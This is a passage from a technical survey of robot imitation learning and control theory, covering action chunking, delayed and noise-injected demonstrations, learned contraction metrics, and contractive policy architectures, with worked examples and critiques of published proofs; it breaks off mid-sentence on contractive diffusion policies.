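*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* tests chunking on tool_hang, a task from the robomimic benchmark in which a robot arm assembles a small frame and hangs a tool on it. Human demonstrators pause and change their minds, which could give chunking an advantage unrelated to stability. To rule this out, the experiment uses demonstrations from a trained expert policy, recorded over 100 successful runs in which it chose its actions deterministically from the full current state.

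They trained networks to predict 4, 8, 16 or 32 actions and varied how many of these the robot executed before reading the state again. For each setting, they trained three networks and ran each 50 times. Executing a few actions instead of one greatly increased the success rate, while predicting further ahead made much less difference. The benefit eventually declined as chunks grew longer. At 20 actions per second, executing all 32 actions in a chunk leaves the robot without feedback for 1.6 seconds.

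These networks predicted chunks directly, without an internal model or any check that the simulated loop was stable. So the results support the proposed mechanism, but the theorem doesn't certify these policies.

### Does the robot need a chunk, or only a delay?

Lazzati and colleagues argue that the benefit often doesn't come from committing to a sequence of actions. They tested delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. Their main benchmarks were Libero, a set of simulated manipulation tasks with camera images and 50 human demonstrations per task, and robomimic, which has 200 per task. The table gives success rates in percent, using the best chunk length and the best fixed delay for each benchmark.

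| Benchmark | Current observation | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero, a fixed delay does about as well as chunking or better, partly because of how people move. On Libero-90, the observation from ten steps earlier, half a second at 20 steps per second, predicted the demonstrator's action best. When opening a drawer, for example, demonstrators stop at the handle before pulling. The state barely changes during the pause, so a policy given only the current state can't determine when to start pulling. But pauses can't be the whole explanation, because chunking also helped on tasks where the current observation predicted the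 action about as well as an older one did, and on tool_hang when the expert was a deterministic policy without such habits.

Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest of the delay's benefit to compounding error. An earlier state has had less time to drift, so it is more like the states in the training data. They assume that the dynamics never enlarge a deviation but may leave it unchanged. If the policy predicts the expert's actions to within ε across the chunk, the lost reward is at most of order (k+1)^(H/k)·ε, both for chunks of length k and for a delay of k. With H = 100, the factor is about 2.6 × 10¹⁰ for k = 10 and 2,601 for k = 50. They prove that chunked policies can't improve on this rate under the same assumptions, so a short chunk still allows very large losses in the worst case. The earlier theorem's bound for a short chunk doesn't depend on H because that theorem requires open-loop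 deviations to fade.

The stability argument for chunks also applies to delays, which can likewise weaken the feedback that amplifies errors. If the policy acts on the state from d steps ago, its simulated loop has had d steps to damp the response to a deviation r, leaving an action difference of at most L·C·ρ^d·r. When such differences occur at every step, the open loop turns them into a gap of at most L·C²·ρ^d·r/(1 − ρ). With C = 2, ρ = 0.8 and L = 1, a delay of 14 steps makes this gap smaller than r, so deviations die out. In the paired systems, a delay of two steps is enough. The largest eigenvalues are 0.93 in system 1 and 0.9 in absolute value in system 2, and the delayed policy still matches the demonstrations if its first two actions are correct.

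But a fixed delay falls well short of chunking on Tool Hang. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the remaining benefit to implicit ensembling. A network that predicts 20 actions learns to predict each action from the current observation, from the one before it, and so on. When the robot executes chunks, it uses these different predictors in turn. To test this, Lazzati and colleagues chose the delay at random at every step, which used all the predictors without executing a chunk. Success on Tool Hang rose from 51.6% to 71.8%, nearly closing the gap with chunking.

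The same pattern appeared on a real robot arm, in three tasks with 50 demonstrations each and 50 trials per policy. A fixed delay gave much of the benefit of chunking, and random delays worked as well as chunking or better.

Ensembling would explain why random delays do better than a fixed one, which the stability argument doesn't obviously predict. But averaging the predictions, the more usual way to use an ensemble, succeeded on only 42.2% of Tool Hang trials, a lower rate than with a single fixed delay. So the random switching itself seems to matter, for reasons that ensembling doesn't yet explain. Ensembles of separately trained networks did help, raising the success rate from 75.2% to 87.6% on Tool Hang and from 12.6% to 41.5% on Transport.

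The two accounts are largely compatible. In both, a learned policy can do harm by reacting to the current state at every step, and acting on older information reduces the harm. In the bound C·ε/(1 − ρ), a chunk or delay can reduce the gain, while an ensemble can reduce ε by predicting better. The accounts differ on whether the robot has to execute chunks. The results from Libero and the real arm suggest that it often doesn't, at least at 15 to 20 actions per second. At 50 to 60 per second, Lazzati and colleagues found that delayed single actions no longer matched chunking, but that treating groups of five actions as one improved them significantly.

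### When the open loop is unstable

Chunking can increase the deviation if the open loop amplifies errors. In the scalar example with growth of 10% per step and errors of 0.01, the deviation can reach 0.36 over a 16-action chunk, compared with at most 0.1 when feedback at every step reduces the growth factor to 0.9. The lower bounds showed that, in the worst case, only different data can help.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* proposes adding noise to the expert's actions during demonstrations. At each step the expert chooses π*(x), but the system executes π*(x) + σz, where z is a random vector of length at most 1 and σ sets the size of the noise. The dataset records the clean action π*(x). The noise pushes the state off the expert's usual path, and the expert's next action shows how to correct the deviation.

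This resolves the ambiguity in the paired systems. Noise makes the first coordinate nonzero, and the expert then multiplies it by −1.4 in system 1 or by 0.9 in system 2. From such a state, the learner can work out the missing entries of the policy without identifying the dynamics.

Noise added to the actions doesn't have to explore every direction in the state space. A policy's errors also enter through its actions, so in a smooth system they initially push the state in the same directions as the noise. The noise explores most in the directions that the expert's loop amplifies most. Errors in other directions are second-order, and the expert's stability keeps them bounded if they are small enough.

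The paper's guarantee assumes that the expert's loop is exponentially incrementally ISS, that the dynamics and both policies are smooth, and that σ is below a limit set by these properties. Half the demonstrations have noise and half don't. The trajectory error, meaning the expected sum of squared gaps in state and action with each step capped at 1, then satisfies

trajectory error ≤ constant × (H/σ²) × squared action error on the mixed data.

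The bound has a factor of H instead of a term that grows exponentially. Halving σ makes the bound four times larger, so the noise should be as large as the smoothness limit allows.

The undisturbed runs are necessary because noise can keep the expert away from the states that matter most. In the system x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), the expert u = −x reaches zero in one step and stays there. With noise, the next state is always σz, where z is a random point in a ball. In high dimensions, such a point almost always lies near the surface, so the noisy expert almost never comes close to zero. A learner could fit the noisy data perfectly and still act wrongly at zero, by an amount proportional to σ². Additional noisy runs would hardly help, but a single undisturbed run would reveal the mistake.

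### Noise on a running robot

The same paper tests noise injection on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with no low-level controller to stabilize it. The expert is a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The experiment compares noise sizes σ from 0 to 1 over runs of 300 steps, with five networks trained for each setting and each network tested on 100 runs. At σ = 1, the noise typically changes each of the six action components by about 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1.

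Large enough noise improved the learned policy's reward considerably. It did about as well as DAgger, in which the expert labels states the learner reaches, and DART, which repeatedly adjusts the noise to the learner's errors. Those methods collected data in five rounds, while noise injection needed only one. When the dataset recorded the noisy actions instead of the clean ones, performance collapsed at σ = 1. The exact share of clean runs mattered little once there were enough noisy ones. Chunking failed badly here, although it had helped a lot on tool_hang.

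Noise can also cause failures during data collection. In a similar test on a simulated humanoid, the experimenters capped the noise at a level where falls cut recorded steps to 80% of the maximum. These falls were harmless in simulation, but a surgical robot or a car would need other safeguards to collect data this way.

### Demonstrations that already cover the neighbourhood

If the expert's runs already vary enough, the learner may not need extra noise. Simchowitz and colleagues prove this for data they call well-spread. At every step after the first, the expert's states must have a probability density whose logarithm changes at a limited rate over some convex region. The probability of being outside that region or close to its edge must be at most a small number p. If the expert's loop is stable, the policies are smooth and the error on expert data is small enough, then

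execution error ≤ c·H·d·C²/(1 − ρ)² × (error on expert data + √p),

where d is the dimension of the state and c is d·(8 + 16B² + 16β²), with B limiting the size of the actions and β their second derivatives. The open loop may be unstable, and ordinary behaviour cloning is enough.

The bound grows only linearly with H, but its constants are very large. With d = 10, C = 2, ρ = 0.9 and B = β = 1, the bound is 1.6 million × H × (error on expert data + √p). The total cost can't exceed H, so the bound is informative only if the error on expert data plus √p is below about 6 × 10⁻⁷, which requires p to be below about 4 × 10⁻¹³.

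The condition on the data is also hard to meet. The density has to extend in every direction of the state space, and the paired systems fail this condition because all the expert's states lie on a single line. Noise in the actions can supply the missing variation if the actions can push the state in every direction. The guarantee for noise injection requires coverage only in the directions where action errors can grow.

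## How are a policy and a contraction metric trained together?

Action chunking and noisy demonstrations can keep imitation errors small without a certificate for the learned loop. If we know the dynamics, or have a good model of them, we can instead search for a policy and a contraction metric at the same time. We search for them jointly because the metric has to suit the closed loop, which depends on the policy.

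### Displacements that no action can affect

The theory behind joint training covers systems in which the action enters linearly:

dx/dt = f(x) + B(x)·u.

A tiny displacement between two runs follows dδx/dt = A·δx + B·δu, where δu is the difference between their actions and A is the Jacobian of the right-hand side with the action held fixed. Manchester and Slotine (2015), in *Control Contraction Metrics*, worked out when some feedback can make every displacement shrink. A difference in action changes the squared length δxᵀMδx at the rate 2δxᵀMB·δu. If δxᵀMB is zero, no action can affect the length at that moment, so the displacement has to shrink without help. A control contraction metric is a metric with fixed positive bounds a and b for which, at every state and action,

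δxᵀ(Ṁ + AᵀM + MA + 2λM)δx < 0 whenever δxᵀMB = 0 and δx ≠ 0.

A cart with position p and velocity v, whose action u is its acceleration, has dynamics dp/dt = v and dv/dt = u. Under ordinary length (M = I), a displacement in position alone doesn't shrink by itself, and the action has no immediate effect on its length. So M = I is not a control contraction metric, and no policy for the cart can pass the plain contraction test.

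Now let M have rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). The action has no immediate effect when δv = −δp. In that case the cart in front is slower, so the gap is already closing. The squared length falls at a rate of 2, so the condition holds for any λ below 1.

Manchester and Slotine concluded that such a metric always yields a controller for every trajectory the system can follow, with overshoot constant √(b/a). Manchester and Chaffey (2017), in *An Amendment to "Control Contraction Metrics"*, gave the counterexample dx/dt = −x + x²·u with M = 1. The condition holds because the action has an effect everywhere except x = 0, where displacements shrink anyway. But a run that starts at zero stays there, so it can't reach the feasible trajectory x = 1, u = 1. The corrected theorem adds a technical condition, which always holds if the columns of B are linearly independent at every state.

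### Finding the metric and using it

If K is the policy's Jacobian, the closed loop contracts when

Ṁ + (A + BK)ᵀM + M(A + BK) + 2λM ≺ 0.

The term MBK multiplies two unknowns, so the average of two solutions need not be a solution, and a numerical search can get stuck. Manchester and Slotine avoid this by working with the inverse metric W = M⁻¹. Multiplying the inequality by W on both sides and writing Y for KW gives

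−Ẇ + AW + WAᵀ + BY + YᵀBᵀ + 2λW ≺ 0.

This condition is linear in W and Y, so the average of any two solutions is also a solution. The search is now convex, which means every local optimum is global, and we can recover the feedback from K = Y·W⁻¹.

K describes how the action should change over a tiny displacement. To track a target state x* with target action u*, the controller adds up these changes:

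1. It finds the shortest curve under M from x* to the current state x. If M is constant, this is a straight line.
2. Starting from u*, it moves along the curve and adds K·δx for each small piece.
3. It applies the total as its action.

One of Manchester and Slotine's examples is dx₁/dt = −x₁ − x₁³ + x₂², dx₂/dt = u, with M = I. The feedback δu = −(1 + 2x₂²)·δx₂ makes this loop contract at a rate of at least 0.5. (They use half this feedback, with which the rate fades to zero as x₂ grows.) Adding up the changes along a straight line gives

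u = u* − (x₂ − x₂*) − ⅔(x₂³ − x₂*³).

With a varying metric, the controller has to find a new shortest curve as the robot moves, which takes time. The usual numerical search for the metric also requires the dynamics to be polynomial or approximated by polynomials. Neural networks can avoid both problems.

### Turning the inequality into a loss

In *Learning Certified Control Using Contraction Metric*, Sun, Jha and Fan (2020) trained a policy and a metric together for systems with known dynamics, using the following steps.

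1. A network turns the state into a matrix C(x), and the inverse metric is W = CᵀC + 0.1·I. This form keeps W positive definite whatever the network's weights.
2. A second network provides the policy, in a form that always returns u* when x = x*. The target trajectory is then itself a run of the closed loop, so the other runs converge to it and not to some other trajectory.
3. The training program draws random combinations of state, target state and target action. It doesn't need to simulate any runs, because the inequality concerns a single instant.
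4. For each sample, it computes the matrix S on the left side of the closed-loop inequality. Automatic differentiation supplies K and Ṁ.
5. If the largest eigenvalue of S is positive, some displacement shrinks too slowly or grows, and the program adds a penalty.
6. A gradient step changes the weights of both networks to reduce the average penalty.

In its simplest form, the loss is the average of max(0, largest eigenvalue of S) over the samples. Suppose the cart uses the policy u = −p − 2v and the required rate is λ = 0.4. The largest eigenvalue is +0.8 with M = I and about −0.35 with the better metric above, so changing only the metric removes the penalty.

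Sun and colleagues approximate the eigenvalue penalty by drawing random unit vectors q and averaging max(0, qᵀSq). (Their paper prints min in place of max, which would leave violations unpenalized.) Writing P for this penalty, their full loss is

(1/N)·Σ [P(Sᵢ) + P(Qᵢ) + Σⱼ‖Rᵢⱼ‖ + P(Wᵢ − 10·I)].

The matrix Q is the left side of a contraction inequality restricted to the displacements that no action can affect. The matrices R measure how far the metric is from meeting a stronger condition of Manchester and Slotine's, which stops large actions from stretching those displacements. Both depend only on the metric, so they push it toward metrics that some policy can use. Training without these terms got stuck with the inequality satisfied at about 1% of points, and adding them raised the share to nearly 100%.

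The last term discourages a large overshoot constant. If W stays between 0.1·I and 10·I, the overshoot constant is at most 10. With λ = 0.5, a disturbance of size ε in dx/dt then causes a lasting deviation of at most 20ε, a gain of 20. *Learning Tube-Certified Control using Robust Contraction Metrics* (2023) extends the method by adding disturbances to the samples and also minimizing this gain during training.

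Limits on the metric's size also prevent training from reducing the penalty just by shrinking M. Multiplying M by 0.01 makes every violation, and hence the penalty, a hundred times smaller without changing how the robot moves. Preciado divides the largest eigenvalue by the trace of M, the sum of its diagonal entries, so that scaling M has no effect. In a matched comparison on a polynomial system, dividing by the trace did not produce more certified metrics within the tested budgets.

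### Better tracking, but no proof between the samples

Sun and colleagues tested nine simulated systems. The table gives results for the four main ones as the area under the curve of tracking error divided by initial error, so lower is better. Each figure is the 95th percentile over random test runs.

| System | State variables | Joint training | Polynomial metric search | Online planning | Reinforcement learning |
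|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planar drone | 6 | 0.659 | 0.975 | 0.892 | 0.735 |
| Quadrotor | 9 | 0.772 | 1.103 | 0.977 | 1.416 |
| Drone near the ground | 6 | 0.588 | not applicable | 0.713 | 0.793 |
| Segway | 4 | 0.704 | not applicable | failed | 1.408 |

The jointly trained policy took less than half a millisecond to compute each action, compared with 3 to 13 milliseconds for the polynomial method and 2 seconds or more for online planning. The comparison with reinforcement learning is less fair, because that method had to learn by trial and error while joint training used the exact equations.

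These results do not prove contraction. Training used 130,000 samples, but for the planar drone each sample consists of 14 numbers: six for the state, six for the target state and two for the target action. A regular grid of 130,000 points in 14 dimensions would have fewer than three points along each axis.

A simple loop shows what can happen in the gaps:

dx/dt = −x − 0.1·sin(20πx).

If we sample x at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, the Jacobian is about −7.3 at every sample, so the loop appears to contract very fast. Halfway between samples, the Jacobian is about +5.3. The loop has a second resting state near 0.084, and a run that starts there never approaches zero. Random sampling would soon reveal the problem in this one-dimensional example, but it can easily miss similar regions in 14 dimensions.

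Sun and colleagues offer two replies. The first is to check a grid and use a Lipschitz constant to limit how much the largest eigenvalue can rise between grid points. They report success for a simple car model with λ = 0.1 and tracking errors of at most 0.1 in each coordinate. The Lipschitz constant was 616.8, so even if the eigenvalue were below −1 at every grid point, no state could be more than about 0.0016 from the nearest one. Part of that constant also came from the largest gradient at 10,000 random points, which leaves the same kind of gap that the grid was meant to close. (Later methods prove the inequality over whole regions, and Harapanahalli and colleagues include such a proof in joint training.)

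The second reply is statistical and uses conformal prediction, a method for setting thresholds from past results. If we draw a new test run in the same way as the earlier ones, its tracking error has at most about a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th percentile of their errors, adjusted for the number of runs. This applies to any controller and needs no metric. But the probability is an average over starting states and targets, so the bound may not hold for a particular starting state. It also may not hold for a robot whose disturbances differ from those in the test. Sun and colleagues note that simulated runs often converge even when the inequality fails at some points, which is plausible because another metric might satisfy it.

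### When only recorded data are available

Rezazadeh, Kia and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Contraction Policies from Offline Data*, drop the assumption of known dynamics. They first train a network to predict the next state from recorded states and actions. For each recorded state x, they then choose a random neighbour x + Δx and use the model to move both states one step forward under the current policy. With M = ΘᵀΘ, the contraction part of the loss is the average of

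‖Θ(x⁺)·(x̃⁺ − x⁺)‖ − ‖Θ(x)·Δx‖,

where x⁺ and x̃⁺ are the two predicted next states. Negative values mean that the pair moved closer under the metric. A second term penalizes the distance from the goal after a fixed number of steps, since contraction alone doesn't determine where the runs meet.

This loss is an average without a floor at zero, so strong shrinking in one place can hide growth in another. Suppose each step multiplies one component of a displacement by 1.2 and the other by 0.5. Displacements shrink to about 89% of their length when averaged over all directions, but a displacement in the first component grows by 20% every step.

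In simulation, Rezazadeh and colleagues compared the method with the same policy trained without the contraction term and with a planner that used the learned model. The table gives the tracking error on a drone with ten state variables for three models of decreasing quality.

| Prediction loss of the model | With contraction | Without contraction | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000057 | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.16 |
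| 0.000114 | 2.21 | 3.32 | 6.46 |
| 0.000264 | 3.57 | no stable policy | no stable policy |

With the best model, the differences are smaller than the spread of the results. The benefit is much clearer with poor models, as we would expect if contraction limits the effect of model errors.

Rezazadeh and colleagues also give a condition under which the policy contracts the true system, but it requires a Lipschitz constant L for the model's error. The error anywhere is then at most the largest error on the data plus L·D, where D is the greatest distance from any permitted state-action pair to the nearest recorded one. If the largest recorded error is 0.001, L is 0.1 and D is 0.5, the bound is 0.051, of which 0.05 comes from gaps in the data. The condition also controls only the average over Δx, so it could accept the example that grows by 20% in one direction.

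They suggest estimating L statistically from the same data, but recordings alone can't guarantee a correct value. In the paired systems of Simchowitz and colleagues, a model of either system would fit the demonstrations with no error, even if the robot were in the other system.

### Using the metric as a reward

In Sun and colleagues' joint training, the inequality applies to one instant at a time, so a policy can satisfy it everywhere and still accumulate more tracking error than necessary. Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran therefore use the metric to define a reward in *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (2025). They first called the method Contraction Actor-Critic and later renamed it contraction-aware reinforcement learning.

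It starts by fitting a dynamics model to data, then trains a metric network and a policy together. The policy learns through proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. At every step it receives the reward

r = 1/(1 + (x − x*)ᵀM(x)(x − x*)).

The reward is 1 when the robot is on the target and falls as the robot moves away. M sets how much each kind of error counts. Cho and colleagues also tried rewarding the policy for satisfying the contraction inequality, but this made training unstable.

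They tested the method on a simulated car, two drone models with six state variables and a quadrotor with ten, training ten policies for each system. The method had the lowest cumulative error on all three aircraft, ahead of Sun and colleagues' method, ordinary PPO and two controllers based on the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a classical method for linear systems. LQR was slightly better on the car, but its controllers took nearly 100 times as long to choose an action.

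On a small wheeled robot started from five positions, the new method stayed close to the path, PPO diverged significantly, and Sun and colleagues' method failed completely. However, Sun and colleagues designed their method for known dynamics, and here it had to use a learned model. The result shows that their method is sensitive to model errors, but not that the reward would be better if the equations were exact.

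Cho and colleagues argue that if some policy contracts the system, the policy that earns the most reward must also converge to the target. They measure each step's shortfall as 1 − r, where r is the reward, and show that a contracting policy's shortfalls have a finite sum. The optimal policy's sum can't be larger, and because the shortfalls are never negative, a finite sum means they must approach zero.

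This argument fails when the algorithm discounts future rewards, as PPO normally does. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that stays as far away as possible forever has a total cost of at most 100. The conclusion still holds if the state space is bounded and the contracting policy reduces the cost at every step. Let V be the lowest achievable discounted cost from the current state, c the cost of the current step and γ the discount factor. Staying at the same cost forever would give a total of c/(1 − γ), and the contracting policy's total is lower by at least a fixed proportion. Since V = c + γV⁺, where V⁺ is the value at the next state, V⁺ must be smaller than V by at least a fixed factor, so the costs shrink toward zero.

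But the theorem describes the best possible policy, which PPO may not find. The theorem also gives no gain for action errors. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions can be hard to satisfy in practice and that the guarantee may not hold during training or execution.

A learned metric can also act as a safeguard outside the policy. *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (2026) trains a metric on simulated runs with stable and unstable controllers, then uses it in a safety filter for reinforcement learning on a real actuator.

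### A robot doing a handstand

*ContractionPPO* (Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a four-legged robot that has to hold a handstand on a moving platform. The policy takes the joint positions as input and outputs target positions, which a low-level controller follows at 200 steps per second. The metric network also receives the position and velocity of the robot's centre of mass, which are available in the simulator but not to the policy on the real robot. This isn't a problem because the metric is needed only during training.

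If e is the difference between the actual and desired state and V = eᵀMe, the contraction penalty is

max(0, (dV/dt + αV)/V + margin),

where α is the required rate at which V falls. The total loss adds this penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to the usual PPO loss and a penalty that keeps the eigenvalues of M within limits. For each sample, the penalty tests only the direction of the current error e. Sun and colleagues' penalty tests many directions, and the contraction inequality requires all of them to shrink.

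Zinage and colleagues compared the method with ordinary PPO and two other learned controllers, RMA and TumblerNet, over 2,500 episodes. An episode counted as a failure if the robot moved more than 0.8 metres from its starting point. The paper gives two conflicting sets of failure rates.

| Method | Failure rate in the results table | Failure rate in the text |
|---|---|---|
| ContractionPPO | 0% | 10% |
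| RMA | 20% | 38% |
| PPO | 99% | 89% |
| TumblerNet | 100% | 100% |
| Contraction penalty with M = I | 100% | not given |

The methods rank in the same order in both sets, and the advantage over ordinary PPO is large in each. In a wind tunnel, the real robot also kept its handstand inside the circle in winds of up to 9.6 metres per second, although training had included no such wind.

No policy can make the cart contract under M = I, but a constant metric that combines position and velocity works. A constant metric may also work for the systems studied by Zinage and colleagues, whose states also contain positions and velocities. They take the failure of M = I as evidence that the metric should vary with the state, but a fair test would compare the learned metric with the best constant one. In Preciado's experiments, constant metrics were enough to certify a polynomial system and the smallest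 region of a power-grid model.

### From the simulator to the real robot

The wind-tunnel result is good evidence of robustness, but Zinage and colleagues also claim a theorem that carries the contraction guarantee over from simulation to reality. The theorem bounds the largest eigenvalue of a normalized version of the contraction inequality by

(a sum of norms) − α,

and concludes that the loop contracts if this is negative. But the inequality contains +αM, so the sign of α should be positive. Take dx/dt = x with M = 1 and α = 3. The printed bound is 2 − 3 = −1, which would certify the loop, while the true value is 2 + 3 = 5 and every displacement grows.

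The theorem still fails with the sign corrected, because the bound is then a sum of non-negative norms and a positive α, which can never be negative. The norms measure how strong each effect is but not whether it stabilizes the robot, so the bound doesn't account for the stabilizing effect of feedback. The theorem also contains only one set of dynamics, so it can't compare the simulator with the real robot. Zinage and colleagues do state that their guarantee covers only the states explored in training.

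A valid transfer argument needs to limit the difference between the two systems. Suppose the real closed loop is the simulated one plus an error term Δ(x), whose size is at most δ₀ and whose Jacobian has norm at most δ₁. The left side of the contraction inequality then changes by at most

μ·δ₀ + 2b·δ₁,

where μ limits how quickly M varies with the state and b is the upper limit on M. If the simulated loop satisfies the inequality with at least this much to spare throughout a region, the real loop contracts there too. Preciado uses bounds of this kind and stresses that finite data alone can't supply them.

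The Jacobian bound is harder to justify. A model error of 0.001·sin(1000x) never exceeds 0.001, but its derivative reaches 1. With a constant metric, b = 10, and a margin of 1, δ₁ can be at most 0.05. A simulator can therefore predict the next state accurately and still mispredict whether nearby runs converge. This matters especially for walking robots, because a foot that touches the ground slightly earlier than in the simulator can change the Jacobian abruptly.

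## Can a policy be built so that it contracts by design?

A policy trained with a contraction penalty can still violate the contraction condition between training samples. Some architectures avoid this by constraining the network so that it contracts for any choice of weights. Training then only has to reduce the imitation error.

### Building the property into the network

Beik-Mohammadi, Hauberg and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Contractive Dynamical Systems*, design the Jacobian first and derive the dynamics from it. A network outputs a square matrix G(x), from which they form

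Ĵ(x) = −(G(x)ᵀG(x) + η·I),

where η is a small positive constant. For any vector q, qᵀGᵀGq is the squared length of Gq and can't be negative, so every eigenvalue of Ĵ is at most −η. To get the velocity at x, they integrate Ĵ along the straight line from an anchor state x₀ with learned velocity v₀:

f(x) = v₀ + ∫₀¹ Ĵ(x₀ + s(x − x₀))·(x − x₀) ds.

If Ĵ really is the Jacobian of f, the plain contraction test holds everywhere, at a rate of at least η.

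In one dimension, Ĵ is always the true Jacobian of f. In more dimensions, a matrix that varies with the state is a Jacobian only if each row is the gradient of some function, and the formula for Ĵ doesn't ensure that. For example, in two dimensions with G(x) = x₂·I, η = 0.1, and x₀ and v₀ at zero, the integral gives f(x) = −(0.1 + x₂²/3)·x. At the state (4, 1), the true Jacobian of this f has rows (−0.43, −2.67) and (0, −1.1), and the largest eigenvalue of its symmetric part is about +0.61. Some neighbouring runs therefore separate at first, although Ĵ is negative definite everywhere. So the construction doesn't guarantee that f passes the plain test for every choice of weights.

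Jaffe, Davydov and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Neural Contracting Dynamics*, avoid the integral. They choose a target x* and write

f(x) = (−QᵀQ + S − Sᵀ − α·I)·(x − x*),

where networks output the matrices Q and S at each state. The terms S and −Sᵀ cancel when we compute the rate of change of the squared distance to x*, so that distance shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt). An added velocity error of at most ε leaves the state within ε/α of the target in the long run. This is an ISS bound that we can read directly from the architecture.

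The incremental guarantee is weaker. Jaffe and colleagues call their model globally contracting, but the theorem they cite provides a metric on each bounded region, with limits that may depend on the region. The earlier system whose runs all settle at zero has the form of their model, with Q = 0 and α = 1, yet no single overshoot constant covers the whole plane. The constant for a given region can't be read directly from the weights.

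### Recurrent equilibrium networks

A recurrent equilibrium network (REN) has a firmer guarantee. Abyaneh, Boroujeni and colleagues (2024), in *Contractive Dynamical Imitation Policies for Efficient Out-of-Sample Recovery*, use the continuous-time version that Martinelli and colleagues developed:

dz/dt = A·z + B·w, with w = σ(v) and v = C·z + D·w.

Here z is an internal state and σ is an activation function whose slope stays between 0 and 1, such as ReLU or tanh. Because v and w depend on each other, the network has to solve for both at each instant, which is why its name includes "equilibrium".

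The one-dimensional case shows how the weights force contraction. Compare two runs and write δz, δv and δw for their differences. The slope limit means that δw·(δv − δw) is never negative. Adding twice this quantity to the rate of change of δz² therefore gives an upper limit on that rate, which simplifies to

−2γ·δz² − (a quadratic form in δz and δw),

where γ is the contraction rate we want. The matrix N of the quadratic form has rows (−2A − 2γ, −B − C) and (−B − C, 2 − 2D). If N is positive definite, the gap shrinks at least at rate γ.

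The architecture uses this argument in reverse. Training adjusts an unrestricted matrix X, the program computes N = XᵀX plus a small multiple of the identity, and N is positive definite whatever X is. The program then solves for A, B, C and D. Suppose γ = 0.5 and N has rows (5, −3) and (−3, 2). Then A = −3, D = 0 and B + C = 3. Splitting the 3 evenly (the split is another free parameter) gives

dz/dt = −3z + 1.5·σ(1.5z).

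The slope of the right-hand side lies between −3 and −0.75, so the network contracts at a rate of at least 0.75, above the required 0.5. In higher dimensions, the same algebra uses matrices, including a learned constant metric.

### Changing coordinates without losing contraction

A constant metric would limit the shapes of motion a REN can produce. Abyaneh and colleagues therefore pass its state through a linear map and a series of coupling layers. A coupling layer splits its input into two parts, z₁ and z₂, keeps z₁ unchanged, and replaces z₂ with z₂·e^(s(z₁)) + t(z₁), where networks compute s and t. We can invert the layer exactly because we can recompute the scale and shift from z₁.

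Invertible changes of coordinates preserve contraction. If z = φ(x) and the z-system contracts in the metric M, a displacement δx becomes Dφ·δx in z, where Dφ is the Jacobian of φ, so the x-system contracts at the same rate in the metric DφᵀMDφ. Jaffe and colleagues give the example dx/dt = Ax, where A has rows (−1, 4) and (0, −1). This system fails the Euclidean contraction test because the largest eigenvalue of (A + Aᵀ)/2 is +1. In the coordinates z = (x₁, 4x₂), the matrix has rows (−1, 1) and (0, −1), and the system passes the test with a rate of 0.5. The resulting bound in the original coordinates has an overshoot constant of 4.

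With nonlinear layers, the overshoot can be much larger. Let dz/dt = −z in two dimensions, and let the output be y₁ = z₁, y₂ = z₂·e^(z₁). Two runs that start at z₁ = −8 with slightly different z₂ begin very close together in y₂, because e^(z₁) is tiny there. As z₁ returns to zero, this factor grows, and the gap in y₂ grows about 137-fold before it shrinks. A useful error bound therefore needs limits on how much the layers can stretch and compress distances, as well as a contraction rate.

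### The plan contracts, but does the robot?

In the method of Abyaneh and colleagues, the network generates a planned path from the starting state, and a low-level controller turns this path into torques or velocities. Contraction applies to the planned paths. If someone pushes the robot halfway through, the plan stays the same and the low-level controller has to bring the robot back to it. The network's contraction helps the robot recover only if the plan restarts from the new state.

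The planner was trained on handwriting motions (the LASA dataset) and on robomimic, then started at random points near the demonstrated starts. The table shows the mismatch between planned and demonstrated paths, measured by soft dynamic time warping, which tolerates differences in speed. Lower values are better.

| Data | Contractive planner | Stable planner, learned Lyapunov function | Stable planner, coordinate change | Behaviour cloning |
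|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting, 2 dimensions | 1.72 | 6.91 | 7.13 | 16.25 |
| Handwriting, 4 dimensions | 2.58 | 9.85 | 10.21 | 27.48 |
| Robomimic, 6 dimensions | 1.71 | 3.27 | 2.67 | 19.94 |
| Robomimic, 14 dimensions | 6.27 | 12.17 | 10.44 | 37.82 |

The two stable planners guarantee arrival at the target but not the route taken, which is probably why they do worse. Abyaneh and colleagues also tested the contractive planner in simulation from 50 starting states, and the average mismatch was 3.68 for an arm and 1.94 for a wheeled robot.

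They also give an upper bound on the squared error from new starting states, and the measured errors stay below it (on two-dimensional handwriting, the measured error is 0.32 and the bound is 0.49). But the proof applies the triangle inequality to squared errors, where it can fail. For example, two errors of 1 in the same direction add up to an error of 2, whose square is 4, but the sum of their squares is only 2. Doubling both terms of the bound fixes the proof. They also estimated the overshoot constant by sampling, so the numerical bound isn't guaranteed to hold.

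If a planner uses the robot's current position at every instant, the low-level controller becomes part of the loop and can destabilize it. Suppose the planned velocity at position x is Jx, where J has rows (−1, −5) and (5, −1). Planned paths spiral inward and contract at rate 1, meaning the gap between any two shrinks exactly as e^(−t). Now let the robot's actual velocity v lag behind the command, with dv/dt = k(Jx − v). Deviations shrink to zero only if k is above 25. At k = 20 they grow by about 22% per unit of time.

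### Contracting the process that samples an action

Abyaneh, Morissette and colleagues (2026), in *Contractive Diffusion Policies*, apply contraction somewhere else again. A diffusion policy starts from a random action and removes noise from it in small steps until it looks like an action the demonstrator would take in the current state. Sampling follows

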